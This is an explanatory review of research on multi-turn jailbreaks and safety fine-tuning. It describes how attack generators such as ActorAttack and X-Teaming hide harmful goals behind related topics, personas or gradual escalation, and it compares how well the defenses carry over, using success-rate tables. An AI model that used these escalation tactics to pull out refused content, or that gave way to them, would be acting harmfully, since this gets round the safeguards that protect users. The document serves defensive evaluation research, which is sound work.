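# Does multi-turn safety fine-tuning hold up against adaptive and unseen attacks?

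## What the training does and what "robust" can mean

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or committing fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks fit into one message, but a multi-turn jailbreak uses a conversation to lead the model, over several messages, to give harmful content it would refuse if asked directly. Since 2024, research groups have tried to prevent this with multi-turn safety fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model on adversarial conversations paired with safe replies. Their papers report steep drops in successful attacks. Whether the training also works against other kinds of attack is a separate question, and part of the disagreement about it comes from different meanings of "robust".

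A multi-turn jailbreak can draw dangerous content out of a model without asking for it directly. As a harmless example, suppose a publisher's chatbot has instructions not to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. It refuses a reader who asks outright. Another reader asks what sort of mystery it is, then which characters have alibis, then whose alibi is disproved in the last chapter. This reader never asks who the murderer is, and each question follows naturally from the previous answer, but the last answer reveals the name.

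Ordinary safety training leaves models open to multi-turn attacks, which Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, attribute to the training data. Safety datasets mostly pair one question with one answer, so a model learns to refuse overtly harmful questions but gets no practice with innocent-looking questions around the same subject. The paper's automated attack, ActorAttack (later renamed ActorBreaker), asks about people and things connected with a harmful goal. It succeeded on 79.0% of goals against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, while the success rates of eight single-message attacks ranged from 0% to 68%. Llama Guard 2, a model that screens text for harm, also rated the messages in ActorAttack conversations as much less harmful than the plain requests.

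Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point to a mechanism in *ShallowDefend*. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (word fragments) of a model's reply, where a refusal would begin. If the conversation so far makes a helpful opening natural, the model doesn't begin to refuse, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening.

### The training procedure

Two public datasets show how the defense works. Ren and colleagues made SafeMTData with ActorAttack. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the much larger XGuard-Train with their own attack system, also called X-Teaming.

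Multi-turn safety fine-tuning starts with a list of harmful goals. Ren and colleagues sampled 600 from the training set of an earlier defense, filtered to avoid overlap with their test goals. Rahman and colleagues sampled 10,000 across 13 risk categories.

An automated system, called an attack generator, then writes attack conversations for each goal. For SafeMTData, one language model attacked another, and the researchers kept the conversations that succeeded, aiming for three different ones per goal. (The main text gives 1,680 training conversations, while an appendix gives 1,000 successful dialogues.) X-Teaming uses several models. One drafts plans, one writes the messages, one scores every reply from 1 to 5, and one rewrites a message when the score drops. It produced 30,000 conversations, which average about five turns, as SafeMTData's do.

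Next, the researchers replace harmful replies with refusals. In SafeMTData, a judge, which is a model that decides whether a reply is harmful, finds the first harmful reply in the conversation, and a refusal takes its place. The earlier helpful replies stay in the context, so the model being trained learns to refuse after several turns of helping. It might learn to notice when the answers are leading toward harm, but it might also learn to recognize what an ActorAttack conversation looks like around the fourth message.

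A model trained only on attack conversations could score perfectly by refusing everything, so the researchers mix in harmless dialogues. Ren and colleagues used two parts ordinary instruction data to one part safety data. Ma and colleagues used equal parts, and matched the harmless dialogues to the attacks in form and length so that the model could not use either to tell them apart. When they varied the mixture, adding attack conversations made the model more resistant to human-written attacks but sharply increased over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

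The last step is fine-tuning, which in its plain supervised form adjusts the model to make the safe reply more probable given the conversation before it. SafeMTData and XGuard-Train were both used to fine-tune models for three passes over the data with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The attacker plays no part at this stage. The set of conversations is fixed, and nothing in this recipe looks for new weaknesses as the model changes. Some related defenses do more. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) lists methods that train on pairs of better and worse replies, and one that trains an attacker and a defender against each other. Ma and colleagues use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse. The model must write down this decision before it replies.

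### Attack success rate and the worst case

Researchers in this literature most often compare defenses using HarmBench, a shared list of harmful goals. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote its 510 goals, 400 in text alone and 110 involving an image, in seven categories that run from cybercrime to misinformation. They set aside 100 for development and 410 for testing, and they ask developers not to tune on the test goals. HarmBench supplies the goals and a way of scoring replies, but the tester chooses the attack that produces the conversation, so readers can't tell from "tested on HarmBench" how hard the attack was.

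The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it, for a harmful behavior *y*, an attack *g* and a model *f*, as

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

where *x₁* to *x_N* are the inputs the attack produces, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's reply, and the classifier *c* returns 1 if the reply carries out the behavior and 0 if not. An attempt counts even if the result is incompetent: code that would not run is still a success for the attacker. Multi-turn papers tend to count by goal instead, and allow several tries at each. For an attack *a*, a budget *b* and a judge *c*, then:

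ASR(*a*, *b*, *c*) = the share of goals for which *a*, spending no more than *b*, obtains at least one reply that *c* marks harmful

Robustness depends partly on the attacker's budget, meaning how many plans, turns, retries or hours the attacker may spend on one goal. Ren and colleagues raised the limit on messages per conversation from two to five, and the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4o rose from 51.0% to 84.5%. Rahman and colleagues, attacking a model trained on SafeMTData, raised the number of plans per goal from 10 to 40, and ASR rose from 70.7% to 97.6%. (Those percentages fit a test set of 41 goals, which would make each goal worth about 2.4 points.) Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If every try had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once 27% of the time with three tries and 99.5% of the time with fifty. Real tries at one goal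 are not independent, since some goals are harder than others, but more tries still raise the chance of success.

The choice of judge changes the attack success rate (ASR) about as much. Ren and colleagues scored their attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in four ways and got 80% from human annotators, 74% from GPT-4o, 58% from Llama Guard 2 and 100% from OpenAI's moderation tool. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the reply-length setting could shift ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods. An ASR of 20% in one paper and 30% in another may therefore reflect no difference between the defenses.

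The ASR just defined belongs to one attack. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a defense would rather know the worst case:

worst-case ASR(*b*, *c*) = the maximum of ASR(*a*, *b*, *c*) over all attacks *a* that fit within budget *b*

Nobody can compute the worst-case success rate, because nobody can list all the attacks. A test gives only a lower bound. If an attack succeeds on 5% of goals, the worst case is somewhere between 5% and 100%. Suppose fine-tuning cuts one attack's success rate from 80% to 20%. If the strongest attack still succeeds on 85% of goals, as it did before the training, the worst case has not improved. Attacks can also be combined. If one works on 20% of goals and another works on a different 15%, an attacker who tries both has, in effect, a single attack that works on 35%.

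An attack that succeeds 90% of the time shows that a defense is weak, provided the judge scoring the replies is reliable; a judge that flags harmless replies will inflate the success rate. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time might mean that the defense is strong or that the attack is poor. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing can fail to break a defense but can never prove it robust, so a failed attack has to be judged by the effort behind it. They recommend testing a defense against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial cap on computing budget.

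HarmBench already gave some reason to take seriously the gap between a model's robustness to one attack and its robustness in the worst case. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found every model weak against at least one of them. They also trained a model against GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of text to add to a request. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. The training also helped against every other attack, but less against attacks that work differently from GCG. All of these attacks used a single message, so the result applies to conversations only by analogy.

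### Six kinds of new attack

No one can test the worst case, so researchers test something the model did not see in training and call it "unseen". The word covers at least six situations, listed here roughly from nearest to farthest from the training data.

1. New harmful goals. The generator and its tactics stay the same, and only the goals change. Training on one list and testing on HarmBench with the same generator meets this condition and no other.
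2. A new base model. The same data trains a different starting model, as when Rahman and colleagues repeated their Llama-3.1-8B training on Qwen-2.5-7B. Even this can fail. Ma and colleagues found that four existing defenses left Qwen3-8B no safer than before until they changed settings that had worked on Llama.
3. A new generator. A different automated system writes the attacks: X-Teaming, say, against a model trained on ActorAttack conversations.
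4. A new tactic. The attack relies on a kind of persuasion or concealment missing from the training data, such as a fictional frame where the training had only gradual escalation.
5. A live adaptive attacker. The attacker reads the defended model's replies, knows or works out how the defense operates, and changes strategy to beat it, with effort to spare.
6. Live human red-teamers, people who try to break the model on purpose. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) describes the standard case, in which experts worked through an ordinary chat interface.

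The middle of the ranking is approximate. Two generators can share most of their tactics, so a new generator may be less novel than its name suggests.

Results also depend on how the tester delivers the attack. In static replay, the tester sends prewritten messages regardless of how the defended model replies. In a live attack, the attacker reads each reply and revises the next messages accordingly. Ren and colleagues ran ActorAttack both ways on five models without added defenses. The average ASR was 72.7% with prewritten messages and 81.2% with messages revised in response to the model's replies. The gap could well be wider on a defended model, because later prewritten messages build on answers the model may have refused to give, though that experiment did not test this. An attack can also be live without being adaptive. X-Teaming rewrites messages and extends plans during the conversation,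 but it follows the same routine whatever defense it faces. Nasr and colleagues ask for an attacker who starts from the design of the particular defense.

Ma and colleagues' evaluation uses "unseen" in two senses. They describe HarmBench as an unseen source of behaviors, which is condition 1. They say that three other test sets measure transfer to unseen attack mechanisms: CoSafe; *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks; and MHJ, a set of 537 successful conversations by human red-teamers, released in 2024. All of these are static replays, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and they name adaptive adversaries as an open limitation. MHJ falls short of condition 6 here because its human-written attacks are replayed without a human attacker. It may also fall short of condition 4, because two of the five attack families in the training data come, by Ma and colleagues' own citations,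 from the paper that released MHJ. The training data therefore probably includes some of MHJ's tactics, though not its conversations.

### The transfer ratio

Raw ASRs make it hard to see how much of a gain carries over, because attacks differ in strength before any defense is in place. A simple ratio helps. It is not a standard measure, and has to be worked out from the ASRs that papers publish:

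transfer ratio = (relative fall in ASR on the unseen attack) ÷ (relative fall in ASR on the attack used for training)

In an invented example, fine-tuning lowers the success rate of the attack used in training from 80% to 20%, a relative reduction of 0.75 (60/80). The success rate of an unseen attack falls from 60% to 45%, a relative reduction of 0.25 (15/60). The transfer ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.33, which means about a third of the protection carried over to the unseen attack. A ratio of 1 would mean that all of it carried over, 0 that none did, and a negative ratio that the training made the unseen attack work better.

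Calculating the ratio requires ASR before and after training for the same model, with the same judge and the same budget for each attack. The ratio can also mislead when ASR is very high or very low. Suppose training cuts an attacker's chance of success per try from 50% to 20%, and the attacker gets twenty independent tries at each goal. ASR then falls from almost 100% to about 99%, so the ratio is near zero despite a real improvement. If a weak attack's ASR drops from 4% to 2%, the relative fall is one half, but on a hundred goals that is a difference of two conversations. The outcome can also be bad even when the ratio is good, because the worst case depends on the ASR that remains.

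Researchers interpret the published numbers in three ways. Rahman and colleagues suspect that training on SafeMTData teaches a model to resist conversations from the system that generated the data but leaves it open to those from another system. Ma and colleagues report that, with their own method, training on enough varied attacks also protects against attack sets the model never saw. Nasr and colleagues would accept neither claim until an adaptive attacker has seriously tried to break the defense and failed.

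## The case that the gains belong to the attack generator

Fine-tuning rewards a model for refusing at the right point in a conversation, whatever cues it used to decide. If one generator wrote every attack in the training data, the conversations will open in similar ways, run to similar lengths, move from question to question in similar steps, and share the prose style of the language model that wrote them. A model can use any of these regularities to predict that a refusal is due, and most of them are easier to detect than the harm, which the generator is designed to hide. A model that relied on them would resist attacks from that generator and few others.

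A model could learn such a shortcut from SafeMTData. One language model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, wrote the attacks, and another, deepseek-chat, wrote both the answers and the refusals. The harmless dialogues came from UltraChat, a general collection of chatbot conversations, few of which are likely to resemble an attack. A rule such as "refuse when a run of factual questions about one person gets specific" might fit nearly all of this data, and a model could follow it without recognizing what makes an answer dangerous.

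### How ActorAttack and X-Teaming differ

If the shortcut is real, testing on conversations from a second generator should expose it, provided they look different enough from the first generator's. ActorAttack and X-Teaming both approach a harmful goal gradually, but they disguise it differently.

ActorAttack hides its goal behind a related topic. *Derail Yourself* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, takes the idea from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that explains events through the people and things that influence them. The system lists people, books, organizations and other things connected with the goal, picks one, and plans a series of questions about it. It writes the whole conversation in advance by guessing the target's replies, then revises it if the real replies differ. The user in these conversations has no specific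 identity. In the detective novel example, a reader using this method would ask how long the butler has worked at the house, what he stood to inherit, and where he was during the last chapter.

X-Teaming disguises the goal by giving the user a persona, a situation and a reason for asking in each plan. The personas in Rahman and colleagues' sample plans include a journalist, a film director and a museum curator. In the detective novel example, the reader would be a theater director who is adapting the book for the stage and needs to know whom to cast as the murderer. That question is fairly direct, and the attack relies mostly on the excuse to get an answer. A model that has learned to be wary of questions about a third party may have learned very little about users who give plausible reasons for asking.

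### What the SafeMTData paper claimed

Ren and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on SafeMTData made models more robust against both their own attack, ActorAttack, and Crescendo, an earlier attack by other researchers. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and steers gradually toward harmful ones, and SafeMTData contains none of its conversations. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate from 78% to 32%, a relative drop of 59%, and Crescendo's from 24% to 12%, a relative drop of 50%. The transfer ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.85, so on these numbers most of the protection carried over to Crescendo.

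The Crescendo result rests on few conversations, though. The percentages fit the sample of 50 HarmBench goals that Ren and colleagues used for their smaller experiments, which would mean Crescendo succeeded on twelve goals before training and six after. The model also lost some usefulness, with its score falling from 77.9 to 73.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 58.5 to 52.4 on HumanEval, a programming test.

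In the later version of the paper, Ren and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal representations rather than just its wording, cut ActorAttack's success rate to 28% using only single-message data. Ordinary fine-tuning on ActorAttack's own conversations did slightly worse, at 32%. This counts against the generator account, because it shows that a model can gain a good deal of protection against ActorAttack without training on its conversations. Those conversations still helped, since circuit breaking with SafeMTData lowered the rate to 16.5%. The generator account is therefore most plausible as a claim about ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the method behind the results that follow.

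### X-Teaming against a model trained on ActorAttack

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData themselves and attacked the result with ActorAttack and X-Teaming. ActorAttack succeeded on 21.4% of goals, down from 79.0% on the model as Meta released it, while X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%, up from 85.5%. The transfer ratio is about −0.10.

The rise in X-Teaming's success rate from 85.5% to 91.8% is weak evidence that the defense made the model more vulnerable. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 159 goals, so the rise would be ten more successes. The more important result is that the defense cut ActorAttack's success rate by almost three quarters but did not visibly reduce X-Teaming's.

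X-Teaming gets ten plans per goal by default, while ActorAttack gets three conversations. Extra tries can hide a real improvement, but they are unlikely to hide one this large. As a rough check, if tries were independent, ActorAttack's fall from 79.0% to 21.4% would mean that the success rate of a single conversation dropped from about 41% to about 8%. The same proportional drop per plan would have taken X-Teaming from 85.5% to about 29%, far below the observed 91.8%.

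Rahman and colleagues' table also lists a contrary result for Crescendo, at 60.0% against the released model and 12.0% against the SafeMTData model. Taken at face value, that is a transfer ratio of 1.10, or full transfer.

Rahman and colleagues probably did not run that test. They state that the 21.4% for ActorAttack came from their own retraining, but they don't say this about the 12.0%, and they describe Crescendo as fully closed-source. Ren and colleagues had already published a figure of 12% for Crescendo against their own SafeMTData model, so Rahman and colleagues most likely copied it. If so, the 12.0% came from a different fine-tuned model than the 21.4% and the 91.8% beside it. The matching figure before training would be Ren and colleagues' 24%, and the fall from 60% to 12% would combine results from two different set-ups.

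Even the smaller fall, from 24% to 12%, is evidence of transfer. A defender of the generator account can fairly reply that Crescendo closely resembles ActorAttack. Ren and colleagues call Crescendo the work most relevant to their own, and both attacks begin with innocent questions and move toward the goal. But this reply weakens the generator account, because if training on ActorAttack protects against Crescendo, the model has learned something about a family of tactics rather than just the habits of one generator.

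### The crossed comparison

If a model trained on one dataset fails against an attack from a different generator, the cause could be a narrow dataset or a strong attack. To distinguish the two, Rahman and colleagues trained models on each dataset and attacked all of them with both generators. Their control model was trained only on ordinary instruction data. This is a better baseline than a released chatbot because further fine-tuning of any kind can undo some of a model's earlier safety training.

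| Safety data added | ActorAttack on Qwen-2.5-7B | X-Teaming on Qwen-2.5-7B | ActorAttack on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| SafeMTData | 8.8% | 77.4% | 8.9% |
| XGuard-Train | 18.2% | 40.9% | 18.9% |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, training on SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate by a relative 59% and X-Teaming's by 2%, a transfer ratio of about 0.04. Training on XGuard-Train cut X-Teaming's success rate by 48% and ActorAttack's by 15%, a ratio of about 0.31. Each dataset worked better against the generator that produced it than against the other, as expected if models learn patterns specific to that generator's attacks.

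The Qwen results show fairly clearly that SafeMTData did not protect against X-Teaming, but they leave open how well XGuard-Train protects against ActorAttack. Assuming 159 goals again, X-Teaming's successes fell from 126 to 123 after training on SafeMTData, and ActorAttack's fell from 34 to 29 after training on XGuard-Train. Chance could easily change either drop by ten. A change of that size would put SafeMTData's ratio somewhere between −0.1 and 0.2, which is poor transfer at either end, while XGuard-Train's ratio could be anything from −0.3 to 0.9.

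The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is firmer. Training on XGuard-Train, which contains no ActorAttack conversations, cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%, or about 40 fewer goals. Training on SafeMTData, which does contain them, cut it to 8.9%, so XGuard-Train achieved about 70% of that reduction. If models learned only the patterns of one generator, XGuard-Train should have left ActorAttack's success rate close to 44%. (The paper's text and table give different X-Teaming success rates for the trained Llama models, so a transfer ratio for Llama would depend on which figures are used.)

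Rahman and colleagues attribute SafeMTData's better score against ActorAttack to the dataset "overoptimizing for this specific attack method". Training against an attack should help most against that attack, so the better score alone would not show overoptimizing, but the failure against X-Teaming supports the claim. But "overoptimizing" suggests that the model got worse elsewhere, whereas on Qwen it only failed to improve. The results support calling SafeMTData narrow, though they don't clearly show that training on it does damage.

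Some of the paper's other tests also suggest narrow learning. Rahman and colleagues ran the same models on single harmful requests, including a set from the WildGuard benchmark worded to disguise the harm. If multi-turn training made a model better at recognizing disguised harm in general, the model should refuse more of these requests. Neither dataset made a consistent difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 25.8% for the control, 27.3% after SafeMTData and 23.7% after XGuard-Train. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding rates were 27.3%, 26.1% and 28.8%. However, a single message lacks the build-up that the training taught the models to watch for, so these tests don't establish how the models behave in a conversation.

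### Other explanations for the pattern

Rahman and colleagues chose X-Teaming's settings (seven messages, ten plans and four rewriting attempts) by testing them on the SafeMTData-trained Llama model. The 91.8% therefore comes from a new generator whose settings were also tuned to this defense, so it is a poor measure of what an unfamiliar generator would achieve.

The tuning was light, though. Rahman and colleagues used a separate set of HarmBench goals to set three limits on attack effort, then used the same settings against most other models, including the released Llama. The tuning gave X-Teaming no information about what a SafeMTData conversation looks like. Higher limits do raise X-Teaming's success rate considerably, so the tuning may explain some of the gap between 85.5% and 91.8%, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why the rate did not drop to 30% or 40%.

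The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. They built X-Teaming and XGuard-Train, and showing that SafeMTData is narrow helps justify a new dataset. Choices readers would never notice, such as how carefully the researchers ran a rival's attack, could tilt the comparison. However, they did publish an unfavorable result, that XGuard-Train does worse than SafeMTData against ActorAttack on both base models. They also released their data, code and trained models, so other groups can repeat the test.

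The difference in dataset size is a more serious problem. Rahman and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train, roughly eight times the 1,680 or so in SafeMTData, and those conversations cover a far wider range of harmful goals. Either difference could explain why XGuard-Train does better against an unfamiliar attack, even if the choice of generator had no effect.

Dataset size can't explain everything in the table, because SafeMTData beats a dataset eight times larger when the attack is ActorAttack. That advantage must come from something about the conversations. Ren and colleagues also found that adding more conversations of the same kind helped very little. A model trained on 500 SafeMTData samples let through 34% of ActorAttack's attempts, and a model trained on all 1,680 let through 32%. They ran that comparison only on ActorAttack, however, so extra data may do more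 to protect against unfamiliar attacks.

The datasets also differ in their victim models and in the instructions used to produce refusals. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attack messages in XGuard-Train, and it also wrote the messages when Rahman and colleagues used X-Teaming to test the trained models, so "the generator's habits" could include Qwen's prose style as well as X-Teaming's personas. The XGuard models may have learned to resist the personas, or they may partly have learned to recognize the prose, and we can't tell which from the published numbers.

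### Tests by other groups

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, report nearly the opposite pattern with a third generator. Their attack, MUSE-A, searches through possible conversations for ones that succeed. They trained models on the results with a form of preference training, which raises the probability of a safe reply relative to an unsafe one in the same context. They tested the models with MUSE-A and with two automated multi-turn attacks absent from the training data, ActorAttack and Chain of Attack (CoA).

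On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate fell from 36% to 1.5% for MUSE-A, the attack used in training, from 14% to 1% for ActorAttack, and from 11% to 0% for CoA. The proportional drop for ActorAttack, which was not used in training, was about 0.97 times the drop for MUSE-A. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 78.5% to 47.5% for MUSE-A and from 57% to 14.5% for ActorAttack, a ratio of about 1.9. The larger proportional drop for the unseen attack on Qwen is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model learns only the patterns of the generator used in its training.

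However, MUSE-A resembles ActorAttack more than X-Teaming does. One of MUSE-A's three kinds of move brings in people and concepts related to the harmful goal, much as ActorAttack does. Another splits the goal into smaller questions, and the third has the user adopt a professional role, as X-Teaming's speakers do. A model trained on MUSE-A has therefore trained against attacks similar to ActorAttack.

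Yan and colleagues' definition of a successful attack may matter even more. After each turn, they ask the model the original harmful question in plain words, with the conversation so far as context, and check whether the reply is safe. Their training examples from successful attacks end with the same plain question, paired with a safe answer. If they also scored ActorAttack this way, every test conversation ended with the kind of message the model had learned to refuse, whichever generator had written the rest. That might also help explain why ActorAttack succeeded only 14% of the time in their tests against Llama-3-8B-Instruct without their safety training, when Ren and colleagues had reported 79% for the same model. Like Rahman and colleagues, Yan and colleagues built both the attack and the defense.

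In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) independently tested XGuard-Train. They rebuilt the XGuard-trained defense on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it and five other existing defenses with their own. Seven multi-turn attacks, including X-Teaming, ActorAttack and Crescendo, succeeded 74.9% of the time on average against the undefended model and 31.4% against the best of the six existing defenses. The attacks' average success rate against the XGuard-trained model was therefore at least 31.4%.

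Miah and colleagues criticize existing multi-turn defenses in general much as Rahman and colleagues criticize SafeMTData. They write that these defenses rely largely on "distributional matching to their adversarial training set", meaning that a defense recognizes conversations that resemble its training data. The 31.4% floor is compatible with this explanation but is weak evidence for it. The figure averages results for X-Teaming and six attacks that XGuard-Train does not contain, so a model equally mediocre against all seven could produce the same average. Miah and colleagues also have a competing defense to promote, though they have no obvious reason to favor one older dataset over another.

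The results make it hard to defend the strict claim that training protects a model only against the attack generator that produced the training conversations. Training on X-Teaming's conversations helped Llama-3.1-8B against ActorAttack, and training on MUSE-A's helped three different models against ActorAttack and CoA. The weaker claim that protection is mostly specific to the generator looks right for SafeMTData. Supervised fine-tuning on one generator's conversations gave strong protection against that generator, probably some against a closely related one, and almost none against X-Teaming.

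### An experiment that would isolate the generator

Rahman and colleagues' crossed design could determine how much of a defense's gains come from its attack generator if only the generator varied. Researchers would have at least three generators attack the same target model with the same list of harmful goals, and one language model would write the messages for all of them. They would keep the same number of successful conversations from each generator, matched for length. One model would write all the refusals, and every training set would include the same harmless dialogues.

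They would then fine-tune copies of one base model on each set, repeating the training several times with different random seeds so that they would not mistake a random difference of three or five goals for a real effect. They would also train a control model on the same harmless dialogues plus an equal number of refusals to plain, single-message requests. This would show how much protection comes from extra safety training of any kind.

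Finally, every generator would attack every model live. The researchers would fix the attack settings beforehand on the untrained model, so that no attack had a chance to fit itself to a defense, and would record the success rate per conversation as well as per goal. The quantity of interest is then simple:

generator effect = (average relative fall in ASR when the training and test generators match) − (average relative fall when they differ)

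This difference will be large if a model learns only patterns specific to its attack generator, and a mismatched model will then do no better than the control. It will be close to zero if the model learns to recognize where a conversation is heading. A middle result is also likely, in which training on one generator's attacks protects against generators that share its tactics but not against the rest.

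One further training set would separate the effect of an attack's tactics from the effect of its wording. The researchers could take ActorAttack's plans, have a different language model write the messages, and train on those instead. If the resulting model did noticeably worse against the original ActorAttack, the first model had partly learned the style of the language model that wrote its training messages. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA would be cheap, and most of the expense would come from running the attacks. Three generators with five seeds each would give 15 defended models, and five controls would bring the total to 20. Running three attacks on each model, with 200 goals per attack, would take 12,000 attempts, each made up of several conversations.

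## The case that the gains carry over to other attacks

Multi-turn attacks disguise a harmful goal in different ways, but they all succeed only if the model writes something the attacker can use. A model that has learned to recognize where a conversation is heading, and what its next answer would reveal, could refuse an attack even if its training didn't include that disguise.

In the detective novel example, the reader asking about the butler and the theater director casting a part make requests that sound nothing alike, but a full answer to either names the murderer. A chatbot that checked its draft answers for the murderer's name would refuse both, even if it had been trained only on readers asking about the butler.

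The gains could carry over from some training sets but not others. If one generator wrote all the attacks, a model may learn to recognize that generator's style more easily than the harm, which could be why training on SafeMTData failed to protect against X-Teaming. When the data includes several kinds of attack, no single style marks all the harmful conversations, so the model gains more by learning to recognize the harm they have in common. A model trained on such data should resist unfamiliar attacks about as well as familiar ones, so its transfer ratio would be close to 1.

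### Training on five kinds of attack

Ma and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that bears directly on this prediction. Their training attacks come from five families, which are Crescendo, foot-in-the-door, SEMA, Echoing and Hidden Intention Streamline. Foot-in-the-door shares its name with the sales technique of winning a small agreement before asking for more. SEMA is an attacker that learns to write multi-turn jailbreaks, and the last two families come from the paper that released MHJ. All five use goals from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. Each training goal went to one family at random, so the subject of a conversation did not indicate the kind of attack.

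Before each written decision to comply or refuse, the defended model also writes a line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. During training, a script supplies the attacker's messages and the model writes its own answers, for up to seven turns. In the rule-rewarded variant, only the last turn earns anything:

reward = 1 if the last decision is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise

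The reward rule needs no judge, because Ma and colleagues know whether each conversation grew from a harmful or a harmless request. The rule also requires a reply, since the model could otherwise earn the full reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. The model makes 16 attempts at each conversation, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score above average. In the judge-rewarded variant, HarmBench's classifier scores the final reply instead, and the model may also steer the user toward something safe.

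For comparison, Ma and colleagues trained six existing methods on the same conversations. Four of them matter here:

- Plain supervised fine-tuning uses refusals on attack turns and helpful replies on harmless ones, all written by the base model itself.
- X-Boundary works on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, designed the training to move the representations of harmful answers away from where they started while holding those of safe answers in place. It also pushes refusals apart from helpful answers to sensitive but harmless questions.
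- MUSE-D is the preference training that Yan and colleagues built on MUSE-A's attacks.
- MTSA replaces a harmful turn with a safe version, continues the conversation from there, and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to safer outcomes later on.

Because the data is held fixed, differences between these models should come from the training method. But Ma and colleagues trained no model on just one of the five families, so their experiment can show that the gains carry over but not that variety is the reason. They also left out SafeMTData and XGuard-Train because they consider these mainly datasets rather than methods.

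### Three outside test sets

Two of the five test sets use the same attack families as the training data. The AdvBench test uses goals held back from training, and the HarmBench test uses goals from a different list. Both meet only the first of the six conditions for an unseen attack, which is that the goals are new. The other three come from outside.

Ma and colleagues used 500 conversations from MultiBreak, a benchmark meant to cover a wide variety of multi-turn jailbreaks. MultiBreak counts as a new generator (condition 3), and its variety means it probably includes some new tactics (condition 4).

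CoSafe's 1,400 conversations test coreference, the use of words such as "he" or "that" to refer back to something earlier. For example, a reader of the detective novel might chat about the butler for two turns and then ask, "So did he do it?" Without the earlier turns, it's unclear who "he" is. None of the five training families centers on coreference, so CoSafe probably meets conditions 3 and 4. Both base models already respond safely to most of CoSafe, which leaves little room for improvement.

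MHJ's 537 conversations have human authors, so they differ from the training attacks in wording and probably in many of their tactics.

The table gives safe rates, the share of conversations whose final reply the judge (GPT-5-mini) marked safe.

| Base model | Training | AdvBench | HarmBench | MultiBreak | CoSafe | MHJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 54.5% | 62.5% | 59.8% | 84.9% | 38.0% |
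| | Plain fine-tuning | 69.4% | 79.5% | 87.0% | 88.5% | 55.1% |
| | MUSE-D | 61.8% | 67.5% | 74.2% | 87.4% | 45.3% |
| | MTSA | 61.6% | 71.6% | 79.0% | 86.6% | 47.1% |
| | X-Boundary | 97.9% | 95.0% | 93.0% | 93.6% | 52.0% |
| | Rule-rewarded | 98.8% | 99.5% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 58.5% |
| | Judge-rewarded | 96.9% | 98.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.2% | 52.5% | 23.8% | 82.6% | 22.3% |
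| | Plain fine-tuning | 59.9% | 65.7% | 49.6% | 88.5% | 35.6% |
| | MUSE-D | 87.6% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 97.4% | 61.5% |
| | MTSA | 79.1% | 90.2% | 85.8% | 97.8% | 70.9% |
| | X-Boundary | 68.0% | 71.1% | 67.8% | 88.8% | 27.4% |
| | Rule-rewarded | 97.1% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 75.2% |
| | Judge-rewarded | 90.1% | 93.6% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 63.1% |

Every method in the table improved on its base model on all three outside sets. If training had taught these models only patterns specific to the five families, their scores on MultiBreak and MHJ should have stayed near the base model's. Plain fine-tuning is the most persuasive case, because Ma and colleagues included it as a baseline and had no incentive to make it look good. On Llama, it raised the safe rate from 59.8% to 87.0% on MultiBreak and from 38.0% to 55.1% on MHJ. The 17-point gain on MHJ is well beyond sampling error, since the 95% intervals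 are about ±5 points for the base model and ±4 for the trained one.

To work out transfer ratios, the AdvBench test can stand in for the attack used in training, since it has the same five families.

| Training | MultiBreak, Llama | MHJ, Llama | MultiBreak, Qwen3 | MHJ, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.07 | 0.84 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| X-Boundary | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.56 | 0.18 |
| Rule-rewarded | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
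| Judge-rewarded | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The prediction holds on MultiBreak, where every ratio is close to 1 or above it. On MHJ, every ratio is below 1, and some are far below it.

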